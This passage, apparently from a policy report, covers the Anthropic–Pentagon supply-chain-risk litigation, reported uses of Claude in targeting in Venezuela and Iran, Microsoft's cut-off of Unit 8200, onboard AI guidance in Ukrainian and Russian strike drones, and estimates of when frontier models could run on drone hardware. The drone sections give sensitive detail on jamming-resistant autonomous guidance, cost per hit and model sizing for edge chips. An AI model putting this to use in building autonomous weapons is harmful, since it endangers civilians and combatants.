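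Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts, which reached opposite results. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Lin ruled that the law covers covert acts and hacking, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She set the designation aside and also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her ruling left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic in the ordinary way.

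The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition of risk. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority read the law to cover any person who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good motives. It answered the kill-switch point by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also thought that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

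Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the neighbouring words in the statute, such as "sabotage", limit it to deceptive and subversive acts, and that Congress had not meant it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The courts disagreed less on the technical question than their rulings suggest. The California court found that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, while the appeals court's answer concerned future versions. A developer whose model runs in a classified cloud therefore has power mainly at delivery, when it can withhold the next version or train it differently. That power matters to a customer that needs the newest model from that one company, but a customer with other suppliers can keep running the old version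 until it has switched.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the department's systems, regardless of the outcome in California.

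### Venezuela and Iran

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the military had used Claude in the operation, through Palantir. The report cited anonymous sources and did not establish what the model had done.

The court records cover the quarrel that followed but contain little about Claude's role. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports that Anthropic put into the record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and Michael identified nothing the company did to stop it. The executive's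 question makes sense because Anthropic cannot see its customer's prompts and had to ask someone to find out what Claude had done.

The United States began a large bombing campaign in Iran on 28 February, one day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The order gave the department up to six months to phase them out. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. In early March The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude inside it, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

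These accounts also rest on unnamed sources. Fox News reported that the military officially confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and maintained that humans make the final decisions. The government has released no logs or target lists, so outsiders cannot tell which targets Claude proposed first, how many of its suggestions the staff rejected, or whether Maven would have produced much the same list without it. It is reasonable to believe that Claude contributed to targeting in Iran, but how much is unknown.

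None of the uses that the newspapers describe needed edge deployment, so a ban on onboard models would not have affected them. Many of the targets in Iran were fixed sites such as missile bases and air defences, and planners had time to study them before the campaign. The coordinates then went into missiles and bombs that have their own guidance and don't need a language model. In Venezuela too, a model in a data centre could have helped read intelligence and prepare the raid.

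The reported uses also involve help with targeting, not autonomous engagement. If Claude suggests a missile depot as a target, an officer approves it and a cruise missile flies to the approved coordinates, a person has selected the target. The missile is therefore not an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, and the strike does not obviously breach Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had never objected to targeting support as such, so it could consistently provide this support while rejecting the proposal to keep Claude in the cloud as a safeguard against autonomous weapons.

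The distinction still depends on the officer doing some real checking. Central Command announced that it had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That pace raises the question of how thorough the checks were. They may have been careful, since many teams work in parallel and staff had presumably approved a large share of the targets beforehand, but Anthropic could not find out.

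### The move to other suppliers

On 9 January 2026, weeks before the break with Anthropic, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into all of the department's contracts for AI services. At the meeting on 24 February, he told Anthropic that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. This was accurate, as Axios had reported the day before that xAI, the maker of Grok, had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems, and OpenAI followed within the week.

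Google signed its agreement in April. According to The Information, a technology news site, the agreement allows any lawful government purpose. It includes a statement that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Anthropic's two concerns therefore appear in Google's contract, but mostly as a statement of intent. On 1 May the department announced a longer list of companies for its classified networks, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Reflection AI, all for "lawful operational use". The full contracts are not public, so some of these companies may have stricter terms than the announcement suggests.

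Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Claude by 10 September and expected to finish by the end of that month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Michael also claimed that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He is not a neutral judge, but nothing in the public record suggests that Maven stopped working or lost an important function after it stopped using Claude.

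Anthropic's refusal therefore restricted little beyond the use of Claude. The department needed about six months to replace the model and could keep using it in the meantime. If another company refused later, the department would probably need less time to replace its model. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model from any company had been a mistake, and that the department's "number one idea" was now to have several.

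The refusal may have had some indirect effect. OpenAI and Google both ended up with language about surveillance and autonomous weapons, which they might not have sought or got if Anthropic had signed quietly, though this is hard to know. If several leading developers had refused together, the department would have had a harder choice, perhaps between accepting limits and using weaker models. But Anthropic refused alone, and at least three rivals were ready to take over the work.

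### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had a power over its military customer that Anthropic lacked, and used it in September 2025. The customer was Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, which stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud. The Guardian revealed this on 6 August 2025 in a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The archive held calls from Gaza and the West Bank, largely in a data centre in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit told the reporters that the archive had been used to help prepare airstrikes.

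Microsoft learned of this from the reporters, not from monitoring its servers. They worked from leaked company documents and interviews with people at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. Three months before the article, Microsoft had announced that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the article, it ordered a second review with an outside law firm. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own accounts, emails and other business records, but not the customer's files, which Microsoft's privacy commitments protect. The records supported parts of the story, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services.

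On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled a set of services, including some cloud storage and AI services, for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company could enforce them without the customer's consent because it ran the servers. But Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military and continued to provide cybersecurity services.

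Unit 8200 had probably moved the archive by then. The Guardian reported that the unit transferred as much as 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud, although neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this. Microsoft was able to switch off the service, but it did so seven weeks after the article appeared, which gave Unit 8200 plenty of time to copy what it wanted to keep.

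## Drones that already carry their own AI in the Russia–Ukraine war

Onboard software was controlling Ukrainian and Russian drones in the final part of their attacks well before OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon. The software consists mostly of small vision models trained for one or two tasks, such as spotting vehicles or keeping a chosen vehicle in the center of the camera's view. No public evidence suggests that any of these drones carries a frontier model, meaning one of the largest and most capable general-purpose models. A rule about where frontier models may run therefore matters for these drones only if carrying one would improve them in some important way.

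### Why developers moved the computing on board

A standard first-person-view (FPV) drone sends video to a pilot, who steers it into the target by radio. A jammer blocks the pilot's commands by broadcasting noise on the drone's frequencies. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which mostly describes 2024, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses the last 300 metres in 11 seconds, so against a portable jammer, onboard software has to replace the pilot only briefly.

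Jamming is the main reason for onboard guidance, but hills and the curve of the earth also block radio signals. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 30 to 40 metres. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but the cable adds weight and limits how far they can fly.

According to the newsletter Trench Art, Ukrainian developers were working on the problem by mid-2023, and at least one company had already tested a targeting algorithm. In the CSIS study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) concludes that jamming makes remote servers unworkable for this purpose. Evidence from the war therefore supports the first step of OpenAI's argument, that a weapon that must work without a link needs its model on board.

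### What the onboard software does

Some of the software replaces satellite navigation, which both armies jam. A camera films the ground, and the drone's computer compares the images with stored satellite pictures and terrain data to work out the drone's position. Ukraine's long-range drones use this method to cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide. People plan the routes in advance, with more than 1,000 waypoints. CSIS found that the Lyutyi, one of the most successful of these drones, still relied mainly on a human operator for its final approach, so a drone may fly itself for most of a 1,000-kilometre journey and need a person at the end.

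Target recognition, a separate function, uses a vision model trained on labelled pictures to mark the parts of the video that look like a tank, a truck or a person. In combat it works from about one kilometre away on average, up from 300 metres in earlier versions. Developers have to keep retraining the models because both armies change their camouflage and decoys.

In terminal guidance, the operator places a cursor on a target and presses a switch, and the software then steers the drone towards it by following that patch of the image from frame to frame. Engineers call this pixel lock. The software does not need to recognise what is in the patch. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing strike drone, follows a moving shape that contrasts with its background, and according to Bondar it does not classify the shape as a particular type of vehicle.

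The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test of pixel lock by NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company. A driver in an SUV tried for half an hour to shake off a drone that kept diving at the car, and failed. The conditions were easy, with daylight, low speeds and no other traffic. The company's first modules could guide a drone over the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 its modules could do so over the last 2,000 metres.

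A drone that can recognise a tank and steer into it has most of what it needs to attack without a human decision, and the rest is largely a matter of design and policy. Another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, has trained software to search for a stationary target such as an oil tank, identify it and hit it without a pilot controlling the drone.

### Hit rates, costs and scale

CSIS reports that onboard guidance raises the share of drones that reach their target from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, and nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison. The interviewees also counted any strike within a "reasonable radius" as a success, even if the drone hit a tank somewhere other than its weakest point.

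Without onboard guidance, a drone's success rate depends heavily on its pilot. Operators told CSIS that cheap FPV drones usually succeed in 10 to 15 per cent of missions, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports that onboard guidance raises the rate from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. It may therefore multiply a novice's success rate by five or more and an expert's by about two. The exact figures are doubtful, but a large improvement is plausible because jamming causes so many piloted drones to fail.

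A guidance module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, costs about $50 to $100. If a $500 drone hits 15 per cent of the time, the attacker needs nearly seven drones for each hit, at a cost of about $3,300. Adding a $100 module that raises the hit rate to 75 per cent would cut the cost per hit to $800. The drop in drones needed per hit roughly matches CSIS's finding that units could use one or two drones for a target that had previously taken eight or nine.

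Adoption was slow at first. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, still thought in 2025 that neither side was using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. By the end of that year, NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules to front-line units, but fully piloted drones were still far more common and caused most of the wounds.

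In Russia, onboard guidance reached mass production with the Molniya drone. Volunteers first built it in small workshops for a reported $300 apiece, and the state then paid to expand production. Versions with better cameras and satellite links cost around $5,000, compared with about $50,000 for the Lancet, an older Russian strike drone. Bondar cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 and 400 of the Lancet in September 2025. All the mass-produced versions of the Molniya have basic AI functions, so Russia was probably launching thousands of AI-equipped drones a month by then. The operator usually still picks the target. This is also true of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that entered serial production in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

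By the summer of 2026, onboard AI seemed to be affecting the course of the war. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) describes widespread attacks on Russian supply lines in July. Tucker's *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (2026) credits a combination of air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming with helping Ukraine retake territory. Neither isolates AI's contribution, and there is no reliable public figure for the share of drones that now carry it.

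The division of labour between human and drone has changed less. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), published on 29 October, reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use a drone from The Fourth Law that flies the last 500 metres itself. A human selects the target, as in the company's system two years earlier.

### The Bumblebee

The Bumblebee is a small quadcopter from Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The company previously used the names Project Eagle and Swift Beat. The New York Times describes one 2025 attack in detail.

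Surveillance drone footage had shown signs that a Russian drone team was using abandoned warehouses near the village of Borysivka. Jammers had stopped two earlier attacks with ordinary drones. For the third attempt, a pilot called Lipa flew a Bumblebee over the area while his navigator, Bober, compared the camera image with a digital map. They agreed on a building, and Lipa locked the drone onto it and flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost its link on the way down but continued, hit an outside wall and exploded. A second drone filmed the strike, but nobody could tell whether it had harmed any soldiers.

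The software took over from the pilot for the last part of the flight. People had found the building, decided it was a military target and chosen when to attack. Under the American definition, this makes the Bumblebee a semi-autonomous weapon, like a jammed drone that continues to the tank its operator marked.

*Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) gives another account, in which the software also helps choose the target. A source close to the company said that the AI identifies targets "which the human operator then chooses from". The source added that the company deliberately built the drone not to be fully autonomous, because the company does not support fully autonomous target selection. No public evidence shows how difficult it would be to reverse the manufacturer's decision in software.

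Evidence about the Bumblebee's performance is weaker. The figure of more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 comes from a sales pamphlet, and the direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent reported by DroneXL (2026) comes from similar material. Russian engineers who took apart a damaged Bumblebee were impressed by its electronics but noted faults typical of a prototype. Their examination could establish what hardware the drone carried, but it provides little evidence of how often Bumblebees hit their targets.

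Perennial Autonomy also makes the longer-range Hornet. United24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reports that it has a range of up to 100 kilometres and costs less than €5,000, citing a German newspaper's unnamed source. Ukraine used Hornets in the attacks on Russian supply lines in 2026.

### The V2U

The V2U is a Russian strike drone that may choose its own targets. Ukrainian specialists have taken apart several and found an Nvidia Jetson, a small, commercially available computer. Drones recovered in June and July 2025 also had a modem for mobile-phone networks. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communicating with an operator, according to Bondar.

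The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody could steer the later drones or approve a target after launch. But the drones may not have chosen their own targets, because a drone without a link could fly to fixed coordinates and use its camera to correct its aim at the end. Bondar concludes that the V2U searches for and selects targets, partly because its software reportedly includes a trained version of YOLOv5, a freely available vision model that finds objects in pictures. The same model would also help a drone recognise a target that somebody had chosen beforehand.

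Reports of the drone's behaviour support Bondar's conclusion. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. However, an operator might have intervened, since drones recovered in the next two months still had modems. Bondar also suggests that V2Us coordinate by recognising painted marks on one another's wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference from pictures.

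Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone. The New York Times had reported in December 2025 that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission. Bondar's later study draws on Ukrainian technical intelligence. The V2U's missing modem makes it a serious candidate for full autonomy, but the evidence that it selects targets on its own remains indirect.

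If Bondar is right, the human role ends at launch. People choose the area, plan the route and decide what the software should look for, but nobody confirms the particular truck or building before the drone strikes. The V2U would then be an autonomous weapon under the American definition, and its vision model would be tiny by AI industry standards. The published versions of YOLOv5 have between about 2 million and 140 million weights. A language model with 100 billion weights is at least 700 times as large.

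Ukraine has tried something similar at least once. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that his company had sent quadcopters to a front-line area, where they switched to a mode that let them search for and attack targets without human control. According to AI Directory's summary, piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. There was no video of the attacks, so something else could have killed the soldiers.

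Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian report, called this the first time fully autonomous AI drones had killed soldiers, but also quoted Kokhanovskyy as saying that it was a test and that the company had never put the method into use. Small Wars Journal raises the question of whether the engineers, the manufacturer or the commander would be responsible for such a killing. Without a recording, an investigator would struggle even to establish what the drone had attacked.

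### Foreign chips and free software

Drone makers on both sides have built these systems from widely available technology. Bondar examined a Ukrainian military intelligence database of parts from captured and crashed Russian weapons and identified 705 drone components that could be relevant to AI. Companies headquartered in the United States made more than half of them, including 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory. Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent.

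The count includes every processor that could in theory run AI software, whether or not it did. It also classifies parts by where the manufacturer has its headquarters, not by who sold them to Russia. China and Hong Kong have become the main route for restricted electronics since 2022, so China matters much more to the supply than its 9 per cent suggests. The Nvidia computers in the V2U and in at least one Shahed-136, a long-range strike drone, show that some capable hardware gets through despite export controls.

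The software is even harder to restrict. Ukrainian companies build on open-source vision tools, and at least one also uses a free autopilot program. They generally train small models on small sets of images, because such models run on cheap chips and are quick to update. Small models can also work better. CSIS reports that a Ukrainian defence ministry team that analyses drone footage found several specialised models much more accurate than one comprehensive model.

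Some of the software has a civilian origin. A Lancet operator told a Russian interviewer that he could switch on an AI aid called "Ira" for the final approach. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, which the Lancet's manufacturer sells for inspecting energy sites and finding fires. Bondar thinks the military and civilian versions probably use the same software.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that his company's AI is "very different" from the kind in the data centres that power Claude. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic kept all their models in the cloud, drones that carry their own AI, such as the Bumblebee, the Molniya and the V2U, could still attack as they do now.

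Language software already helps with the earlier steps of the kill chain in Ukraine. A system called Griselda transcribes intercepted Russian conversations, reads chat messages and places the locations it finds on a shared map, so that drone operators can fly out to check them. Griselda's founder estimates that it cuts the human labour by 99 per cent. Griselda can do this far from the target, where jamming around a tank does not affect it, and a more capable model in a data centre could well improve it.

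### What the small models cannot do

Technicians told The New York Times that these AI weapons are usually "brittle", can do only a few things and hit less accurately than a drone with a skilled pilot. A captain in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade said that if developing a truly capable autonomous weapon were like climbing the stairs of the Empire State Building, developers would still be on the first floor. No drone has yet appeared that can stay in the air for a long time, distinguish many types of target, rank them and pursue the best one without human help.

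Simple ranking of targets may not need a large model. A programmer could give each type of vehicle a score, so that a drone that detected an air-defence launcher and a truck would attack the launcher. The newspaper's reporter thought developers could extend existing software in roughly this way, with more training and computing power.

Judging context is much harder. A vision model may correctly label a vehicle as a van, but the van could be carrying ammunition or evacuating a family. A soldier may be trying to surrender. Telling these cases apart may depend on what happened a minute earlier, the unit's orders or a radio report, none of which is in the pixels the drone is following. At present, the operator is supposed to consider these things before locking onto the target.

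A general-purpose model might handle some of this, since it can combine pictures with written orders and reports. It could also misjudge the situation, and CSIS warns that even today's smaller models can behave unpredictably in combat. The possible benefit is smallest for a drone like the Bumblebee, whose crew has already made the decision, and greatest for one like the V2U, which gets no human input once it is in the air. Such a drone would have to carry the larger model on board, so a cloud-only rule could keep a frontier model out of it, at least until someone else offered a comparable model small enough to fit.

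## How soon a general-purpose model could fit on a drone

Today's frontier models need far more memory than a small drone's computer has, so no small drone could carry one even if a contract allowed it. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, estimates that it will be at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best can fit on most drones.

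The forecast assumes that drone hardware limits stay roughly the same and that models keep becoming more efficient at the recent rate. It also covers only model size. GovAI considers general-purpose models too slow for many fast-paced drone tasks and not yet reliable under changing conditions, and a smaller model could still have both problems.

### Memory and speed

The memory a model needs, in bytes, is roughly its number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Developers often store weights at 16 bits each and then quantize them, or round them, to four. At four bits, a model with 8 billion weights needs 4 gigabytes, and one with a trillion weights needs 500 gigabytes. The leading closed developers do not publish the sizes of their models, but the largest open-weight models have more than a trillion weights, so a trillion is a reasonable example.

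A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the processor reads from memory the weights used to produce it. The number of tokens per second therefore cannot normally exceed the memory bandwidth (how much data the memory delivers each second) divided by the bytes read per token. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano Super, which sells for $249, has a bandwidth of 102 gigabytes a second. If the processor reads 4 gigabytes per token, the limit is about 25 tokens a second.

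The table applies the same arithmetic to three of Nvidia's small computers, using the company's published specifications.

| Computer | Memory | Bandwidth | Maximum power | Speed ceiling, 8 billion weights | Share of a trillion-weight model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 25 W | 25 tokens/s | 1.6% |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 60 W | 51 tokens/s | 13% |
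| Jetson Thor | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 130 W | 68 tokens/s | 26% |

Real speeds are often well below the ceiling. Nvidia's *What Are the Best Platforms for Running Open-Source AI Models on Drones* (2026) gives nine tokens a second for a model with 9 billion weights on the Orin Nano Super, where the ceiling at four bits would be about 23. Less memory is also available than the table suggests, because the operating system, the camera images and the model's record of the conversation take up some of it. Nvidia's example for the 8-gigabyte Orin Nano is a model with only 2 billion weights.

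The trillion-weight model would barely fit on four Thors, which together have 512 gigabytes of memory and draw up to 520 watts. It would also be very slow if the processor had to read every weight for every token, because reading 500 gigabytes at one Thor's bandwidth takes nearly two seconds.

Many large models avoid most of this reading through a design called mixture of experts. The developer divides much of the network into blocks called "experts", and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. If the trillion-weight model used 32 billion weights per token, the processor would read 16 gigabytes instead of 500, and a Thor's bandwidth would allow about 17 tokens a second. But the router may pick different experts for the next token, so all 500 gigabytes still have to be in fast memory. If the idle experts were kept on a fast flash drive, which delivers perhaps 7 gigabytes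 a second, loading 16 gigabytes of new experts would take more than two seconds.

*Frontier Reasoning Reaches the Edge*, published by Nvidia in September 2026, reports tests of two models on Jetson computers that show how much speed the design can add. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 30 billion weights but uses 3 billion for each token, while Qwen3.8-27B uses all 27 billion. At four bits per weight, they need similar amounts of memory, 15 and 13.5 gigabytes, but Nemotron produced 123 to 138 tokens a second and Qwen 28 to 34.

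Qwen's speed is above the simple ceiling, which would be about 20 tokens a second even on a Thor. Nvidia achieved this with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. If several guesses are right, the processor gets several tokens from a single reading of the weights. Combined with quantization, this made output up to 6.28 times as fast as at 16 bits. Speculative decoding slightly increases the memory needed, because the draft model has to be stored too.

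### Power and price on a small drone

The central problem, according to the Georgetown University study *Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023), is that most top-performing models depend on plentiful computing and electricity, which are scarce on a drone. A small strike drone's battery might hold 150 watt-hours. Over a 20-minute flight, a Thor at full power would use 43 watt-hours, more than a quarter of the battery, and the drone would also have to lift the computer and its cooling. An Orin Nano Super would use about 8 watt-hours.

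Price matters just as much for a weapon that explodes on arrival. An Orin Nano Super raises the cost of a $500 drone by half. The Thor developer kit went on sale in 2025 at $3,499, seven times the price of that drone. It would add only 7 per cent to the cost of a $50,000 drone. GovAI therefore expects sophisticated autonomy to appear first on small numbers of large, expensive systems and on drones that draw on computers elsewhere. It expects cheap, mass-produced drones to have more limited models on board.

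### How fast capable models are shrinking

Quantization has already delivered most of the savings it can offer. Going from 16 bits per weight to four cuts memory by three quarters, and Nvidia finds that quality stays close to the original. Even at one bit, which would probably damage the model badly, a trillion weights would fill 125 gigabytes, almost all of a Thor's memory. So a frontier-level model needs far fewer weights to fit on a small drone.

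One way to make a small model more capable is distillation, which trains it on a larger model's outputs. Nvidia used distillation to transfer some of the abilities of its larger Nemotron 3 Ultra to Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Better data and training methods also help, and several researchers have tried to measure the combined effect.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of weights that a reference model would need to get the same test scores. A model with 2 billion weights that scores as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of three. Using 29 open models and five common benchmarks, they found that the highest density grew exponentially:

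ln(ρ_max) = At + B

Here ρ_max is the highest density at time t, and A is about 0.007 per day. Density doubles when At grows by ln 2, or 0.693, which takes 99 days, about 3.3 months. In one example, a model with 2.4 billion weights matched a 7-billion-weight model released four months earlier.

If that rate continued, the timeline would roughly match GovAI's forecast, although the following calculation is not GovAI's own. If today's best model has a trillion weights, an equally capable model for an AGX Orin might have 100 billion and fill 50 gigabytes at four bits per weight. That tenfold reduction equals 3.3 halvings and would take 11 months. A version for the Orin Nano Super could have at most about 8 billion weights, which would require seven halvings and take 23 months. If the best model has five trillion weights instead, the times become 19 and 31 months. These figures suggest that a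 forecast can hardly be more precise, because the choice of computer moves the date by a year and the unknown size of the frontier model moves it by about eight months.

The trend may not continue, and its measured speed depends on which benchmarks and reference models the researchers choose. Xiao and colleagues also warn that distilling or pruning an existing model usually gives a smaller model with lower density than the original. A company therefore has to train a small model well instead of just compressing its best one until it fits. That training takes money and skilled people, although less computing than before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

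Other measures also show fast progress. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) divides a model's accuracy on a set of tasks by the power it draws, which suits a machine that runs on a battery. It reports a 5.3-fold improvement between 2023 and 2025, from better models and better chips together. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Falling prices are weaker evidence about drones, because stronger competition among cloud companies also lowers prices without making models smaller.

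Chips are improving too, but unevenly. According to Nvidia, the Thor has more than 7.5 times the computing power of the older AGX Orin, but only twice the memory and a third more bandwidth. The extra computing power helps the Thor process camera images faster, but memory matters more for the size of the model and the speed of its answers. GovAI notes that makers of rival chips claim more computing power, better efficiency or lower prices than the Jetson, so these limits may ease faster than Nvidia's products suggest.

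### Evidence from consumer computers

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single top gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion weights, scored 74 per cent in July 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models of December 2024, had scored 75 per cent.

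The gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, half as much as an AGX Orin, so the larger Jetsons could hold the same models. They would run them much more slowly, because the card's memory is six to nine times as fast and the card can draw more than 500 watts. By this measure, a large drone could already carry a model roughly as capable as the best models of about a year ago. The lag is longer for a drone that can only power an Orin Nano.

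More recent estimates vary. Deepu Talla of Nvidia said in Electronic Design's *Mini SOM Brings LLMs to Robots and Drones* that today's small and medium models are as accurate as last year's largest ones. Nvidia was launching a small Jetson for drones and robots at the time, so it had a reason to be optimistic. Osman (2026) forecast slower progress in *The Desktop Frontier*, estimating that the capability of GLM 5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, would fit on one RTX 5090 gaming card in roughly 18 months. Since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, the best closed models would be nearly two years ahead of what a gaming card can run.

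The largest estimate comes from Tunguz, an investor, who calculated that the number of weights needed to match GPT-4o fell 450-fold in 23 months. The small model he compared was Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which Nvidia recommends as a starting point for the Orin Nano, so it is at least small enough to run on that computer. But the calculation relies on one coding benchmark and a guess at GPT-4o's size, which OpenAI has never published.

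### What the benchmarks leave out

A small model that matches a large one on an exam may still be worse in other ways. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B scored 62 per cent on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, while GPT-4o scored 49 per cent in May 2024. But GPT-4o was slightly ahead on LMArena, where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one, with 1,343 points to 1,330. Gpt-oss-20B also reasons at length before it answers, which raises exam scores but takes time that a drone may not have.

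Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer than six to twelve months. *How far behind are open models?* supports this, finding that public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. Some of that difference might come from the outside companies that ran the open models, since such companies sometimes run them incorrectly.

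The model size needed to store facts has shrunk much less than the size needed to reason. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models with 1,400 questions about facts that they cannot work out, such as the year an obscure museum opened. Larger models nearly always did better. Across 100 open-weight models, the improvement of newer models over older ones of the same size was a tenth of what the Densing Law predicts and indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that facts do not compress as well as reasoning does.

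This is because facts take up space. Li cites earlier experiments which found that a language model can store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per weight. At two bits, 8 billion weights can store 2 gigabytes of facts, and a trillion can store 250 gigabytes. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted knowledge better than the number used per token, so these models run faster but don't hold more knowledge in the same amount of memory.

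How much this loss matters depends on the mission. A model on a drone searching for tanks in one valley doesn't need facts about museums, and the crew could load a file of local maps, vehicle types and markings for it to consult. The loss would matter more if the drone came across something missing from the file, such as an unfamiliar ambulance marking or a rare type of vehicle, which a large model would have a better chance of recognising.

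None of these benchmarks involve flying. The closest to a drone's work in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is a test of visual and spatial reasoning on 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. AI models' scores rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones. But the test uses still photographs, while a drone's target may move, hide or shoot back. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs came closer with Drone-Bench, in which a model has to pilot a drone that locates and follows a target.

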